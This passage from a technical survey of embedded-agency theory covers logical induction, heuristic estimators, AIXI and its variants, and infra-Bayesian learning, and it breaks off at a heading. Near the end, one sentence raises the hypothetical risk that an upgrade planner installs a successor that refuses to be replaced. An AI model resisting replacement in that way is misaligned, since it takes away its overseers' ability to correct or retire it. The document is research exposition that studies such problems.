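To prove that such a P exists, they assign to each coherent function the set of coherent functions that are certain of all the true intervals for its values. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then shows that some function belongs to its own set, and that function is the P they need. Such a fixed point is possible because they use probabilities instead of truth values. Swapping 0 and 1 leaves neither unchanged, but the function that turns x into 1 − x, which extends the swap to all the numbers in between, leaves 1/2 unchanged.

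The proof doesn't give a way to find P, and program D shows that no algorithm could compute it. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that P also cannot give positive probability to the statement that it satisfies the condition, even though it does. Let R be the statement that P is coherent and satisfies the condition, and let H be a statement equivalent to "if R, then P('H') < 1".

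1. Assume R. If P('H') were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of that, and so certain of H, which would make P('H') = 1. So R implies that P('H') = 1, and hence that H is false.
2. If R is false, H is true because its if-part fails. H is therefore equivalent to "not R", and P(H) = 1 − P(R).
3. If P(R) were above 0, P(H) would be below 1. The reasoner would then be certain that P('H') < 1, and so certain of H, which contradicts P(H) < 1. So P(R) = 0.

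The original hope was that a reasoner could start with a little confidence in R and become more trusting by updating on it repeatedly. This fails because the reasoner assigns R probability zero, and updating on it would mean dividing by zero. A different coherent function can be certain of R, but then R is false of that function.

### Beliefs as market prices

Logical induction starts from the other end. It gives up coherence on any particular day and insists on an algorithm. Garrabrant and his co-authors treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market that opens once a day:

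1. A slow process of deduction adds to a list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, the list might hold every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.
2. The algorithm sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents is a belief of 75%.
3. Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader is a program whose running time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³. Its output is a strategy, which makes the number of shares it trades in each sentence a continuous function of the prices so far.
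4. Each trader's holdings then have a value in every "world" that deduction has not yet ruled out. A world assigns true or false to all sentences, respects "and", "or" and "not", and makes every sentence on the list true.

A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all remaining worlds, never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. The market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. If "1 + 1 = 2" cost 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Its possible losses would stop growing once the proof appeared, and it would then make 50 cents a day.

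A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and shares in φ and ψ cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 together and are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, because at least one of the two sentences is true there. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if a market paid out only on proof, a sentence's price would reflect only its chance of having a proof. If shares are valued by worlds instead, an undecidable sentence can keep a price above zero, and its price and its negation's price add up to $1 in the long run.

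To set prices, the algorithm first combines the traders into a single firm. It gives each trader a budget, so that one trader's losses can't ruin the rest, and arranges the firm so that if any trader exploits the market, the firm does too. It then looks for prices at which the firm can't profit. One rule for adjusting prices is to raise a sentence's price when the firm would buy it and lower the price when the firm would sell, keeping it between 0 and 1. Because the traders' strategies are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit in any world. The algorithm searches by brute force for fractions close enough to these prices that the firm gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, which limits its total gain to $1.

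The resulting prices converge, and in the limit they are coherent. More usefully, a sentence's price can be close to its final value well before the sentence is proved. For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. For each n, the sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, but it may take far more than n days to check. If the price of the nth sentence on day n kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, make at least 5 cents and repeat. So these prices tend to $1. If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they look, the price on day n of "the nth digit of π is a 7" tends to 10 cents.

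### "My price today is below 0.6"

For each day n, let χₙ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.6". Each χₙ is the market's version of the sentence G.

Suppose the price is 0.55 or less on infinitely many of the relevant days. χₙ is true on each of those days, so a share bought for at most 55 cents is worth $1. Deduction will eventually confirm this, because anyone can recompute an old price. A trader who waits for each confirmation before buying again never risks more than 55 cents at a time and makes at least 45 cents on each share. Now suppose the price is 0.65 or more on infinitely many days. χₙ is false on those days, so a trader can sell a share for at least 65 cents and never pay anything out. Either case would let a trader exploit the market. Since the market can't be exploited, the price must eventually stay between 0.55 and 0.65. The same argument works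 for any margin, so the price tends to 0.6.

These traders have to adjust their trades continuously as the price changes, so they can't switch suddenly between buying and doing nothing. The first one can buy a full share at 55 cents and taper off to none at 60.

Each day, the price is either very slightly below 0.6, which makes χₙ true, or not below 0.6, which makes χₙ false. The proportion of true sentences among χ₁, χ₂ and so on keeps returning arbitrarily close to 60%. If traders could predict that the price was more than 60% likely to end up below 0.6, they would buy, which would push the price up.

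### What a logical inductor can know about itself

Like the theorem about the slow program, the theorem on self-knowledge is about patterns. It applies to any sequence of sentences φₙ that is quick to write down. On day n, the reasoner also has a price for the sentence "today's price of φₙ lies between these two bounds". If the price of φₙ is inside the bounds by some margin, the price of this second sentence is close to 1, and if it is outside by that margin, the price of the second sentence is close to 0. Both the margin and the error shrink to zero as n grows. As with the 2013 function P, the self-knowledge is accurate except at the boundary.

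Two further theorems concern later days. In the long run, today's price of φₙ equals today's expectation of its price on any chosen later day. A logical inductor therefore never settles into a state where it expects its price for such a sentence to rise tomorrow, because it would already have raised it. The other theorem is about trust, and says roughly that

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

Even if the inductor currently assigns φ a low probability, it assigns φ a probability of at least 95% conditional on later assigning it more than 95%.

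The exact theorem replaces "more than p" with a gradual threshold because of sentences like χₙ. Let φ be equivalent to "my later price for φ is below 0.5". If the inductor supposes that the later price is 0.5 or more, then φ is certainly false, and it should expect its later self to be wrong. If it supposes only that the price is extremely close to 0.5, on either side, it should be about 50% confident in φ.

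By Löb's theorem, no proof system can trust all its own proofs in this way. A logical inductor can trust its later prices because this requires only that it has no way to improve on them, not that they are right. Its trust in PA is similarly limited. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" tends to $1 as n grows, but the price of "PA is consistent" settles strictly between $0 and $1, since PA can neither prove nor refute it.

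This last point reflects a general obstacle. If a computable method's beliefs are coherent in the limit, it cannot become certain of every true statement of the form "this holds for every number" as it checks more and more numbers.

The planner would get less from these theorems than it needs. All of them describe the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their bounds on how soon the guarantees take hold are poor. They also call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". When the planner has to decide, its prices could still be badly wrong, including those for sentences about its own prices. The trust also holds only between earlier and later days of one unchanging algorithm, while the planner is considering new code. Demski and colleagues' tiling theorem needed an agent that doesn't underestimate its own later choices. The theorem on expected prices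 supplies something like that, but only in the limit.

Logical induction also has no method for deciding which questions deserve more thought, and it doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. If an agent reliably takes the $5, the price of "the agent takes the $10" tends to zero. The agent then estimates what would follow from taking the $10 using a ratio of two tiny prices, and traders gain almost nothing by correcting that estimate.

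### Estimates that come from arguments

A logical inductor assigns high probability to the next output being 0, 1 or 2 because the earlier ones were. Mathematicians often have a better reason to believe an unproved statement, because they have an argument for it that falls short of a proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask what rules such arguments follow. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation.

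Their main example is the number of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Nobody knows how to calculate the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime, but treating the two events as independent gives about 1/(ln N)². Near 10,000 this is roughly 1 in 100, so we should expect about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, though there are actually four. As N grows, the expected number of pairs grows without limit, which is a reason to think there are infinitely many.

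This step relies on the presumption of independence. A reasoner with no information about how X and Y are related estimates the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. A later argument can overturn this estimate. For example, the same reasoning gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is also prime, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. For twin primes, all the known corrections together raise the estimate by only about 30%. One correction is that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and so twice as likely to be prime as a random number.

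A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and returns "true", "false" or "don't know". Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator, which would take a quantity and a set of arguments, and always return a best guess. They list six properties it should have, including that the estimate of a sum should be the sum of the estimates, that proofs should constrain the result, and that irrelevant or repeated arguments should change nothing.

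An estimator fails if it always returns the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that the arguments leave possible. For example, let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four estimates should add up to 1. The midpoint estimator gives each product 1/2, for a total of 2. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. They also expected that a valid argument would sometimes make even a good estimator less accurate, for instance if the argument included one correction but not another that cancels it.

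An estimator could also be asked about itself. A natural test of self-trust is whether it expects its own errors to average zero, since otherwise it should already have corrected them. Löb's theorem doesn't clearly rule out passing this test, because it concerns systems whose conclusions are final, while an estimator's conclusions can be revised. For example, take a set of arguments π, and let X be 1 if the estimator's guess for X from π is below 0.6, and 0 otherwise. The guess from π is bound to be wrong. But if the calculation of that guess is then added to the arguments, the estimator can get X right from the larger set without contradiction, because X is defined only by the guess from π. It is unknown whether any estimator can pass the test while keeping the six properties, because nobody has one to examine.

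### Beliefs that undermine themselves

Some philosophers think that no probability is rational for a sentence like G or χₙ. For example, let B be the statement "Alice's confidence in B is below 0.5". If Alice knows exactly how confident she is, she can work out whether B is true, and her confidence is wrong whatever it is. If it is 0.5 or more, B is false and her confidence should be 0. If it is below 0.5, B is true and her confidence should be 1.

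Michael Caie argued in 2013 that such cases count against the laws of probability themselves. A common defence of those laws is that obeying them makes one's beliefs more accurate. Accuracy here means a small squared distance from the truth, where the truth is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. But B's truth depends on what she believes, so she should compare each set of beliefs with the facts as they would be if she held it:

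| Confidence in B | Confidence in "not B" | B would be | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | True | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | False | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | False | 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | False | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

The last row is the best anyone can do, and its probabilities add up to 1.5. Betting doesn't help her choose a probability either, because she loses at least 50 cents at any level of confidence in B. At 0.5 or more, she would pay at least 50 cents for a $1 bet on B and lose that money. Below 0.5, she would sell the same bet for less than 50 cents and have to pay out $1.

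In *Self-referential probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) answers both arguments. On accuracy, she suggests that the agent should judge other possible beliefs from the standpoint of its current ones. If its confidence in B is c, the error it expects from switching to x is c(1 − x)² + (1 − c)x², which is smallest when x = c, so it has no reason to switch. This protects the laws of probability but doesn't determine which value of c the agent should start from. On betting, she suggests that the agent should not bet on B in line with its confidence. Rabinowicz made a similar concession about bets on one's own choices. The reason in both cases is that the bet stops measuring the belief.

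Another response is to stop assigning every sentence a single probability. In the semantics of Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability*, some sentences have a probability that is settled only to lie between 0 and 1, inclusive. But the difficulty can return in a new form. Let C be the statement "you do not have a definite confidence of 0.5 or more in C". If someone has no definite confidence in C, then C is true, and she can see that it is true.

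The same complaint applies to the price of 0.6, which is never close to the truth value of χₙ, since that is always 0 or 1. A trader that bought whenever the price was below 0.6 and sold otherwise would make at least 40 cents every day. The criterion excludes this trader because its strategy switches abruptly from buying to selling at 0.6. If such strategies were allowed, no prices could satisfy the criterion. Garrabrant and his co-authors interpret the restriction as a limit on precision, meaning that traders see the prices but don't react to small enough differences. That is a fair description of people, who can't tell a confidence of 0.6 from one of 0.6000001, but it is harder to defend for a program that stores its prices as exact fractions and can look them up.

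## What goes wrong when the world is larger than the agent and contains it?

A logical inductor has beliefs about mathematics but takes no actions. Emmy has to act, and she has to learn which world she is in, even though that world contains her and is larger than she is. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the best-known theory of learning and acting in an unknown world, but it assumes that the agent is outside the world. Some researchers have tried to adapt AIXI to agents like Emmy, while others have started over with hypotheses that describe only part of a world.

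### AIXI

AIXI builds on a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff's predictor considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and discards a program once it gets an observation wrong. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a program can compute those probabilities (Soares, 2015, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*).

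Hutter added actions in 2000. At each step k, AIXI sends an action aₖ to the world and receives a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. It chooses its actions like this:

```
ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = the sum of 2^(−length of q) over every program q
                   that outputs e₁…eₘ when given a₁…aₘ

aₖ = the action that attains
     max   Σ   max    Σ      …   max   Σ    (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)
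     aₖ    eₖ  aₖ₊₁   eₖ₊₁       aₘ    eₘ
```

- Each q is a program for a possible world. It reads the agent's actions and outputs percepts. Every extra bit of length halves its weight.
- ξ adds up the weights of the programs that fit a given history, so programs that contradict the percepts so far drop out.
- The rewards run from the present step to the last one, m.
- Each Σ averages over the percepts that might come next, and each "max" picks the best action. They alternate because AIXI will see each percept before it chooses the next action.

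Suppose one step is left and only two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so AIXI is 80% confident in the first. If the left button gives a reward of 1 under the first program and 0 under the second, and the right button gives 0.5 under both, the left button has the higher expected reward, 0.8, and AIXI presses it.

### No world that AIXI considers contains AIXI

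No program can carry out Solomonoff's method. If one could, a version of program D could run it and always output the bit to which the method gave the lower probability. The method would then never learn that sequence, even though the sequence is computable.

AIXI isn't computable either. To simulate a world that contained AIXI, a program would have to compute AIXI's actions, which no program can do. AIXI considers only worlds that programs can simulate, so none of them contains AIXI, though some contain computable approximations of it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that the exact class of worlds is a little larger, but that AIXI lies outside that class too.

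A computable version has the same problem. Soares describes a predictor that considers only programs below a certain length that run for at most t steps between observations. The predictor needs more than t steps to simulate them all, so any world that contains it does too. The predictor therefore gives probability zero to its own existence. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, said of the general problem that "the agent just is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space".

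### Which guarantees need a grain of truth?

The grain of truth condition requires the true world μ to have a positive prior weight w. The learner's overall probability for any history x is a sum over hypotheses, and one term of that sum is w times the probability that μ gives to x. So

ξ(x) ≥ w × μ(x)

Most of what Bayesians can prove about learning rests on this inequality. If the true world is a 20-bit program, w is 2⁻²⁰, so ξ(x) is always at least 2⁻²⁰ times μ(x). If that world is also deterministic, μ(x) is 1 for what actually happens, so ξ(x) never falls below 2⁻²⁰. Each time the learner gives the correct percept a probability of 1/2 or less, ξ(x) at least halves, so this can happen at most 20 times, however long the learner runs. Solomonoff's convergence theorem uses the same inequality. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins (1962) proved under a similar but slightly weaker condition that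 a learner's forecasts eventually merge with the true probabilities.

If w is zero, the inequality reduces to ξ(x) being at least zero. The learner may still predict well, but nothing guarantees it. It may also become certain of something false, like the learner whose only two hypotheses about a biased coin were both wrong.

The condition is hardest to meet when the world contains other learners. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may not belong to H itself, and if Bob uses a strategy outside H, Alice's assumption about him is false. The grain of truth problem is to find a natural class that contains its own learners. A variant of AIXI makes progress on it by using reflective oracles, idealised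 devices that answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracles. Where a definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random. Kosoy and Pathak still consider the general problem open.

### Would AIXI drop an anvil on its own head?

Critics say that a good approximation of AIXI, if given a robot body, might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen. The formula evaluates this action as though AIXI would still be there to choose the best action at each later step up to m. AIXI can't represent the hypothesis that the computer under the anvil chooses its actions.

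Hutter replies that AIXI could learn the necessary caution. People have long believed in souls separate from their bodies and have mostly got along fine. One objection is that people also feel pain, and those who can't feel it often injure themselves badly. But engineers can give a robot the equivalent by lowering its reward whenever its sensors register damage. AIXI could learn to avoid these signals long before it understood what they meant.

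Cole Wyeth was not convinced at first, but he and Hutter eventually found that they had been assuming different things about how AIXI treats past actions that it would not have chosen. Suppose that engineers put electrodes into AIXI's hardware and make it press the wrong button. On the simplest reading of the theory, AIXI accepts the press as a fact and carries on, so it learns nothing about its hardware. But AIXI could also recalculate, from its percepts alone, what it would have done at each step, and compare this with what it sees its body doing. It would then see the interference as a regularity in the world and could learn how the interference works.

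Wyeth proved that this second version handles any computable interference as well as ordinary AIXI would if the interference were part of its environment. After some harmless tampering, it should be able to infer that a falling anvil would interfere with its actions permanently. This supports Hutter, but only for a modified AIXI whose engineers keep it safe while it learns.

The modified version would still plan upgrades poorly. It can learn that damage makes its actions worse than the ones it calculates, but its model has no clear way to represent an upgrade that would make its actions better than the ones it can calculate now.

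Learned caution also doesn't help when thinking has effects on the world. In Soares's Heating Up game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or do a very large amount of computation to crack the box open and take all ten. A thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. AIXI's formula assumes the world responds only to the agent's actions, but in this game it also responds to the heat from the agent's computation. An agent that simulates a vast number of worlds before every move would lose the prizes before it chose an action.

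### Joint AIXI

An obvious repair is to let the agent's hypotheses predict its own actions. AIXI's programs take the actions as input and predict only the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study "joint AIXI", which applies Solomonoff's method to the whole sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…, so that each program also predicts the actions. To evaluate an action, joint AIXI treats it as one more piece of data and computes which percepts would probably follow. Programs that predicted the agent's actions well gain weight, so the actions count as evidence about the world. Wyeth and Hutter call the result a kind of evidential decision theory.

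Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this repair fails. Wyeth and Hutter test it in about the simplest world possible. The actions are 0 and 1, there is nothing to observe, and the reward equals the action. They show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles into predicting that the next reward will match its latest action. The probability it gives to the whole run of rewards tends to zero. Ordinary AIXI's probability for the same rewards never falls below a fixed positive amount, because a short program can compute each reward from the action.

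The failure involves programs that print a few symbols and then stop. Because of them, Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. For example, the predictor might give 54% to the right symbol, 6% to the wrong one and 40% to no symbol at all. The normalised version divides the probability of each symbol by their total, which gives 90% and 10%. Wyeth and Hutter show that normalised joint AIXI learns every deterministic world, whatever the actions are. These worlds include the sequences on which the original fails, so the original's recurring mistake must be to expect no symbol rather than the wrong reward. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to worlds that involve chance, but this is an open problem.

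In the negative theorem, an adversary picks the actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever pick such actions itself. The best policy in the copying world is to send 1 every time. If joint AIXI did that, its history would be an easily computable string of ones, which it would learn to predict. But no theorem shows that it would settle on this policy or behave well in more complicated worlds.

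### Agents that their world computes

Even joint AIXI does its calculations somewhere outside the world. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed this assumption in two stages. They first moved the agent's code and memory into the world, where other things could change them, while a separate machine still ran the code. Then they let the world run the code too. The value of an agent becomes

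V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

where the sum is over all possible πₜ. Here πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the world at time t, ρ gives the probability of each possible content, u measures how good the history is, and γₜ says how much time t counts. The best agent is the initial string π₁, up to some maximum length, with the highest value. The formula contains no actions, because once the world is running, physics determines everything. Orseau and Ring conclude that genuine choice belongs only to whoever writes the initial string.

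They illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed local rules. The agent starts as a square block of cells, and u is 1 while a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Other patterns drift across the grid and can destroy the heart. The best initial block is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. That block may need to detect and dodge the drifting patterns, but no part of it has to represent the goal.

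This is probably the most faithful description of Emmy's situation, but it gives a designer little to work with. Soares notes that ρ must already contain our beliefs about the world, and he was asking where those beliefs should come from. He calls this question naturalized induction, meaning how an agent should learn about a world that computes the agent. Among other things, he asks which worlds the agent should consider, and whether it should score better for building new sensors or for making its surroundings easier to predict. Wyeth and Hutter similarly say that the framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions.

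### Hypotheses that describe part of a world

Learning theorists usually deal with a missing grain of truth by proving weaker, "agnostic" guarantees. These assume nothing about the world and ensure only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak report that such guarantees are hard to obtain outside supervised learning, in which a learner studies labelled examples. Agents that act over many steps usually need an impractical amount of experience to achieve them.

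*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Kosoy and Alexander Appel, 2020) proposed a different approach. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it is true if the world always behaves according to some member of the set. It can therefore give exact probabilities for some things and leave others unspecified. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that can assign fixed probabilities to its own movements but can only predict that the people around it will behave within certain limits. Such a hypothesis can be small enough to store even if the world is enormous.

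The set must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Isaac Levi called such sets credal sets. The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the members, a kind of ignorance economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. The agent scores each action by its lowest average reward over the set and picks the action with the highest score.

Suppose a coin's chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent can buy bets that pay $1:

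| Offer | Lowest average gain | Highest average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Heads for 25 cents | 5 cents | 45 cents |
| Heads for 40 cents | −10 cents | 30 cents |
| Tails for 40 cents | −10 cents | 30 cents |
| Heads and tails for 40 cents each | 20 cents | 20 cents |

Not betting is worth zero, so the agent buys the first bet. It refuses each 40-cent bet on its own but buys the two together, because one of them must win. A Bayesian would never refuse both single bets. If the chance of heads is p, the bets are worth p − 0.4 and 0.6 − p dollars, which add up to 20 cents, so at least one is worth buying. The infra-Bayesian agent can also toss its own fair coin to decide which single bet to buy. This is worth 10 cents on average whatever p is, as long as p can't depend on the result of that toss.

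Planning for the worst case gives the agent a guarantee, which planning for the best case would not. If one of its hypotheses is true, its average reward will be at least the minimum guaranteed under that hypothesis. The grain of truth condition becomes much weaker, but someone still has to choose sets that include the truth and are narrow enough to be useful, since a set that allows every possibility would guarantee nothing.

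### What the caution costs

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In one test it chooses between two slot-machine arms. The first pays out with a chance between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a chance between 0.4 and 0.8. These chances may change every round, for unknown reasons. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of a payout each round. It does so even if the first arm pays more for a thousand rounds, because its hypothesis allows for an opponent setting a trap. To learn from experience, the agent would need several hypotheses that it could tell apart using evidence. A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over the allowed chances would also choose the second arm, so this test shows an advantage only over Bayesians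 with less sensible starting beliefs.

In another test, one arm pays 1 with a chance of 0.7 and the other with a chance of 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also occasionally costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to being in a risky world. Regret here is how far an agent's expected reward falls short of the best policy's:

| Worlds | Agent | Median total regret |
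|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian who expects 99% risky | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian who expects 1% risky | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian who expects 1% risky | 0.4 |

The agent is well protected against a badly wrong prior, but in mostly safe worlds it does about a hundred times worse than a Bayesian with a good prior. Whether this tradeoff is reasonable depends on how bad the disasters are and how much people trust the prior.

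### Learning without changing one's mind

An agent that works with sets also needs a new way to update. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent gets $1. Otherwise, the agent is told that the ball is not yellow, bets on red or black, and gets $1 if the bet is right.

Before the draw, the plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, and the chance of that could be as low as 1/3. The plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has a chance of exactly 2/3, so the agent plans to bet on black. If it then learns that the ball is not yellow and applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, the worst case for red is still 1/3, but the worst case for black is 0 because there may be no black balls. The agent therefore abandons its plan and bets on red.

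In infra-Bayesianism, each distribution also has an offset, a number that records the value of possibilities the agent has ruled out. If the chance of yellow was y, the offset becomes y, because the agent would have won $1 if the ball had been yellow. A bet on red is then worth 1/3 + y, and a bet on black is worth (2/3 − y) + y = 2/3. The worst cases are again 1/3 and 2/3, so the agent keeps to its plan. When each hypothesis has only one member, the rule gives the same results as Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues confirmed that their agent then behaves exactly like a Bayesian one.

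Sets of probabilities are much older than infra-Bayesianism. In a second interview with AXRP (2022), Kosoy said that she and Appel had contributed to the update rule, combined the sets with the theory of learning from rewards, and applied the result to problems like Newcomb's.

### Newcomb's problem with sets

In Newcomb's problem, an infra-Bayesian agent can be wholly ignorant of the prediction and still take one box. Kosoy and Appel's original device was to add a rule that if the agent ever does something that the predictor didn't expect, it receives an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana. With a perfect predictor, the payoffs are:

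| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the second box only | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent looks only at the worst case, so Nirvana never affects its choice. The rule removes the combinations that can't happen, and the agent takes one box. A later treatment, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, avoids infinite rewards by using distributions whose probabilities can sum to less than 1.

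In Newcomb's problem, the infra-Bayesian agent makes the same choice as an evidential agent that gives wrong predictions probability zero. The two differ in counterfactual mugging, where a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. An evidential agent that has seen tails can only lose by paying, so it refuses. The infra-Bayesian agent still counts the value of the heads case, as it counted the yellow balls. Because a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, the infra-Bayesian agent pays, as updateless decision theory recommends.

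Aryal and colleagues ran Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor, $1 in the first box and $10 or nothing in the second. If the predictor is right with probability α, the expected payoff is 10α dollars for taking only the second box and 11 − 10α dollars for taking both, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. Their agent chose correctly on each side of this threshold, but they had told it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and that the predictor reads its policy, so it had nothing to learn. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* goes further and analyses agents that face such problems repeatedly, including versions of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes or a slightly unreliable predictor.

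A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* asked why not just combine ordinary Bayesian beliefs with updateless decision theory. The reply was that infra-Bayesianism's main advantage is in worlds that the agent's hypotheses can't fully describe. That seems right, so the case for infra-Bayesianism depends mostly on how well its agents can learn in such worlds.

### Learning bounds

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) began a series of results on this. A bandit problem is a choice among slot-machine arms, repeated for T rounds. In the infra-Bayesian version, a hypothesis assigns a set of distributions to each arm, and in every round an adversary picks one distribution from the set for the arm that the learner pulls. The learner doesn't know which hypothesis is true. Its regret is

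T × V* − (its expected total reward)

where V* is the best worst-case reward per round for someone who knows the true hypothesis. If regret grows like √T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Kosoy proved a bound of this form for a large class of problems in which rewards and constraints are linear.

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory in 2025. They improved the linear bound so that it grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of its square. They also obtained a √T bound for agents that act over many steps in episodes that each start afresh. Their algorithm estimates what the world might do by imitating a prediction market, a method that resembles logical induction. But their algorithms may be too slow to use in practice.

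Kosoy and Pathak found a case with a fast algorithm. The arms and outcomes are points in two balls, and a hypothesis consists of linear equations between the arm and the average outcome. For instance, it might fix the total of two quantities but not how the total divides between them. In a simplified version of the algorithm, the learner keeps a region of arm–outcome pairs that it considers possible. It picks the arm whose worst outcome within the region is best, plays it many times and averages the results. If the average falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it. The learner never has to find out about outcomes that the adversary could choose but doesn't.

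This simple version's regret grows as about T^(2/3), and the full version's as about √T, which is the best possible rate. The full algorithm runs in time polynomial in T and the size of the problem. Several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for a large family of problems that have no known fast algorithm.

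All these bounds compare the learner with V*, which is an easier standard than the best arm in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose it because, in some problems with many steps, any learner's regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. The bounds also assume that the learner loses only a round or an episode when it makes a mistake. But the upgrade planner may get no second attempt if it installs a version that refuses to be replaced.

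### Which computations does the world run?

The infra-Bayesian agent described so far has inputs and outputs, like Alexei. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, removes them. Each hypothesis describes both the results of computations and the physical state of the world, and different hypotheses may describe physical states in different terms. Roughly speaking, a mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which computations the world is running. The agent locates itself by finding where the world runs the agent's program.

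The idea behind the transform is that a physical system runs a computation if the system would have been different had the result been different. A calculator displays 56 when someone enters 7 × 8. If the product were 54, it would display 54. A stone with "56" carved on it would look the same either way. This test makes sense only if the agent leaves open what the product is. With ordinary probabilities, the transform implies that more or less every program is always running, so the theory needs Knightian uncertainty about the results of programs. It also needs Knightian uncertainty about the agent's own future choices, or it can't compare them. The theory agrees with Levi on this point. The agent's self-model can include its own program, but it must not contain a definite forecast of what that program will choose.

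Under the theory's monotonicity principle, running an additional computation can never make things worse. Most people would disagree if the computation were a mind in pain. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that "every solution I know requires biting a strange philosophical bullet". She had made little progress on the theory's open problems in the year since publishing it, because she had mostly been working on bandits. She had found no new flaws, however, and still considered it her best guess about naturalized induction.

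## What do "agent", "boundary" and "self-model" mean for a physical system?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is used to find where the world runs the agent's program, so someone must first specify which program is the agent. For the upgrade planner, this isn't obvious. An engineer could call the planning code the agent and treat the server as part of its surroundings, or she could count the server, or even the company that pays for it, as part of the agent. The physical process is the same in each case, and the laws of physics don't determine which part of it is the agent, which is its world and which is its self-model.

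### A table of options

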